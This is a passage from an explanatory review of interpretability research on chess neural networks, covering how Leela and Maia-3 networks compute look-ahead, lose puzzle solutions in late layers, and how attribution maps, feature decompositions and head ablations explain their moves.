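| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | Wrong, because the score depends on the guard of g6 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.39 | Right, because the score doesn't depend on the mate |
| C | 0.95 | 0.94 | Right, because the high score has some other source |

Network C scores the position correctly for the wrong reason. It may respond to the black king's exposed position, for example, and it gives nearly the same score when there is no mate.

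Testing only one altered board can mislead, because the bishop may have been useful on its old square for other reasons. A safer test breaks the combination in several ways, such as blocking the rook's path or opening another square for the king, and makes the same changes in a similar position without a combination. If the network's output drops only in the original position, the drop probably comes from breaking the combination.

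A better attribution method may help with network A, since a second guard of g6 or a flat gradient can hide a piece that the score depends on. Network B's score doesn't depend on the mate, so no attribution method can find it there. A network like B may never have computed the mate, or it may have computed it in a middle layer and lost it later. Telling these apart requires examining the intermediate layers.

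### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Sandmann and colleagues obtained a full set of move probabilities from every layer of the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. They adapted the logit lens, a technique from research on language models. For each layer, they zeroed out everything that later layers would add, kept the later rescaling steps, and passed the 64 activations to the policy head.

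These intermediate policies play recognisable chess, and their strength rises from 351 Elo before the first layer to 2268 for the full network. In one puzzle, the top choice changes from queen moves to captures, then to checks and a rook move, and the correct knight sacrifice becomes the top choice only in the final output. In many other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the correct move is the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output.

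They collected 8,648 unsolved puzzles with the same filters they used for solved ones. They also required the full network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network can finish these combinations but doesn't start them. The line ends in mate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of those mates come on the third move, as in the queen sacrifice on h7.

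The solver gives up material in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The filters favour sacrifices, so a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles offers a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones. In the 8,648 puzzles, 68.3% of the moves that replace the solution are quiet.

A correct move in a middle layer is weak evidence that the network calculated anything. Early layers tend to favour captures and later ones checks, and most of the solutions are captures, checks or both. A layer with a general preference for captures would find many of these sacrifices without calculation. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

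In puzzles the network failed to solve, the patterns resembled those in solved puzzles, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, somewhat lower than for solved puzzles. In one example, cutting the single attention connection from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the small probability the network gives the correct move can depend on the combination even when the network plays another move. An attribution map of the correct move could therefore highlight the combination's pieces even if a map of the chosen move does not.

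The look-ahead mechanism doesn't explain every case. Sandmann and colleagues also cut the same connection in puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. The move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other connections or simpler preferences were enough to keep it there.

### A preference for safe moves

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still has the solution after its last attention step. It then loses the solution in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately and so can't bring in information from other squares.

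To find out what changes, the researchers measured which properties of a position each layer's policy favours. Let π_ℓ(m) be the probability of move m after layer ℓ, and let Δc_m be the change that the move makes to a property c, such as the safety of one's own king. The layer's preference for that property is

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m.

The values of c come from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8. Early and middle layers give more weight to threats against the opponent, while late layers give more weight to king safety and to reducing the opponent's threats.

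The researchers then tested whether this shift causes the errors. Using positions from ordinary play, they computed the direction in the network's activations that increases its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They shifted the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction by half their average length. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or size of the shift. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

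This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the network had already calculated each recovered solution. On the general set, the network with the same shift solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles there, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 belong to the second group. Making the network more aggressive helps on puzzles in general, because their solutions are often aggressive.

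Training teaches the policy to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training targets don't favor the safe moves. They confirmed that forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, but they ran the causal tests on only one network and don't describe exactly how it implements the preference for safety.

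### The value head before and after the sacrifice

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the solver a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. Because the two heads favour different moves in these puzzles, a map of the policy and a map of the value head may explain different evaluations of the same combination.

For the value head, it also matters which board the map explains. The 97.0% figure is for boards after the first move. Three of the paper's worked examples also give the win probability for the original position.

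| Combination | Win probability before the first move | Win probability after the correct first move |
|---|---|---|
| Queen sacrifice leading to a back-rank mate | 12.3% | 100.0% |
| Queen sacrifice leading to mate on the third move | 8.3% | 99.3% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins material | 4.5% | 97.9% |

Before the first move, Stockfish rates all three positions as clearly winning, while the value head rates them as probably lost. The value head's evaluation changes completely once the sacrifice is played. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

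In the first position, White wins by taking on c8 with the queen. The policy gives this move 54% after layer 13 but only 29% in the final output, which gives 64% to taking on a7 with the queen. An attribution map could explain at least three outputs here, and the maps should differ.

- A map of the chosen move should credit whatever makes the capture on a7 attractive.
- A map of the value head on the original board explains why White is probably losing. Removing a white piece can lower White's win probability by at most 12.3 percentage points, however vital the piece is to the mate.
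- A map of the value head after the capture on c8 explains a near-certain win, so a piece that is needed for the mate can receive a large credit.

Comparing the maps before and after the first move would show whether the value head starts to depend on the mating pieces, although an empty mating square would still receive no attribution.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from another Leela network. Playing the policy's top move solved 93.5% of the same 10,000 puzzles. Trying every legal move and choosing the one that led to the best value solved 97.2%, with about twenty times as much computation. The second method is a search one move deep, so its result doesn't show that the value head detects these combinations from the puzzle's initial position.

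### The pawn that holds back a mate

Three studies from 2026 look for explanations in a network's internal features or attention heads instead of its input squares. None traces the value output.

Lin and colleagues' study of the Leela network BT4 is the most complete. They split the network's computation into features using substitutes for each layer's attention and feed-forward steps. Each substitute has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. To attribute a move, they apply occlusion to features instead of pieces, subtracting one feature at a time from the network's activations and recording how the move's probability changes. They then test which of the most influential features affect one another.

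Three chess players rated how consistent the features' meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5. Feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. The main case study also uses direct interventions. In its position, a bishop on d3 supports an immediate queen mate on h7, but BT4 slightly prefers a pawn capture on g7.

| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
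|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the connection from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.4% |
| Copy the feature for a black rook's protection onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Take White's own pawn off g2 | 91.7% |
| Remove the internal feature that detects this pawn | 90.6% |

The pawn on g2 seems to have nothing to do with the mate, but an occlusion map of the mating move would give it a score of about −63 percentage points. That score would be accurate. The odd result comes from the network, though someone who expected the map to explain the chess might call the map a failure.

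Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the network treat its queen and king as well protected, which favours a more conservative move. Their tests support this only in part and leave most of the pawn's effect unexplained. Suppressing a feature for queen exchanges raised the mating move's probability by 3.6 points, compared with 63 for removing the pawn. Marking g7 as exposed to a rook lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by about 3 points, compared with more than 35 for removing the pawn.

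The bishop features are redundant in the same way as two pieces that guard g6. Cutting all three connections lowers the mating move's probability by only about 5 points, because other features carry similar information. When the researchers subtracted twice the features' contribution, the probability fell to 0.7%. But this pushes the activations past zero in the opposite direction instead of just removing the information about the bishop, so it probably exaggerates how much the move depends on the bishop.

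BT4 rarely misses such a simple mate. Without search, it solves 99.6% of puzzles with mate on the first move, 97.0% with mate on the third and 70.7% with mate on the ninth. So in long forced sequences, a saliency map of its chosen move will fairly often explain a mistake.

One of Lin and colleagues' further examples contains features for the landing square of a later move. The position has the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 as Jenner and colleagues' main example. Several features for rook attacks are active on h4, and late features pass this information to g6, where the knight lands. These features connect the sacrifice with the mate more explicitly than patching does, because they show that the threat on h4 comes from a rook. But this is a single example, and Lin and colleagues give no figures for how often such features occur.

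The substitutes also omit part of the computation. In every layer they account for more than 60% of the variation in the original step's output, but the fit is weaker for attention in the middle layers. Patching found information about the third move in roughly the same layers, so the missing part could matter for forced sequences. Some features have no clear meaning.

BT4's last layer contains features that accompany very high or very low values, but they tend to be active on every square of the board. They may help identify a position that the network evaluates as won, but they can't show which squares make it so.

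### Knight checks and forks in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues apply a similar decomposition to Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They decompose only the feed-forward steps of two middle layers and interpret each feature by looking at the positions and squares where it is most active. One feature marks squares that a knight can move to with check. Another marks squares that a pawn can advance to and attack a bishop, and a third marks likely targets for an enemy pawn push.

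All three can mark empty squares, but they concern either side's next move, and none of the features described marks the square where the third move lands. The paper describes the first 38 features in an arbitrary order, and labels six of them uninterpretable and a seventh only partly interpretable. Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary and report no tests of whether removing a feature changes the output. The features therefore show what information is present in two layers, but not what the network's move or score depends on.

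The third study, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), does test the output. It examines knight forks in a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3. In its running example, a knight moves to f4 and forks the king and queen. The opponent has to answer the check, and the knight takes the queen on the third move. The capture lands on an occupied square, unlike the rook's mate on h5.

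Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, so Litman could vary the skill level without changing the network. He removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded the change in the fork's raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect.

In 368 positions where a knight fork was the network's top choice at every rating, this average still moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and the highest rating. Two heads in later layers became four to eight times as influential, and at a rating of 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect of all the heads. One of them, L5H2, appears to connect valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them.

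Part of the shift is unrelated to forks, because the knight blunders to which the network gave the highest probability in the same kind of position also moved about 0.32 layers deeper, even though they became less likely as the rating rose. To isolate the fork's effect, Litman altered the boards, for example by moving the enemy king to a nearby safe square so that the knight attacked only the queen. The shift was 0.86 layers for the full fork, 0.40 when the knight gave only check and 0.34 when it attacked only the queen.

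Longer combinations didn't produce larger shifts. Compared with the best other move in each position, the solution shifted 0.15 layers deeper for mates on the first move, 0.10 for the third and 0.12 for the fifth, with overlapping error margins. For sacrifices, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The network may still use the later moves, because a head can process a longer line without sitting in a deeper layer.

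Litman measured move scores and did not search for features on the landing squares of later moves. He also removed only one head at a time, so the test can miss heads that duplicate each other.
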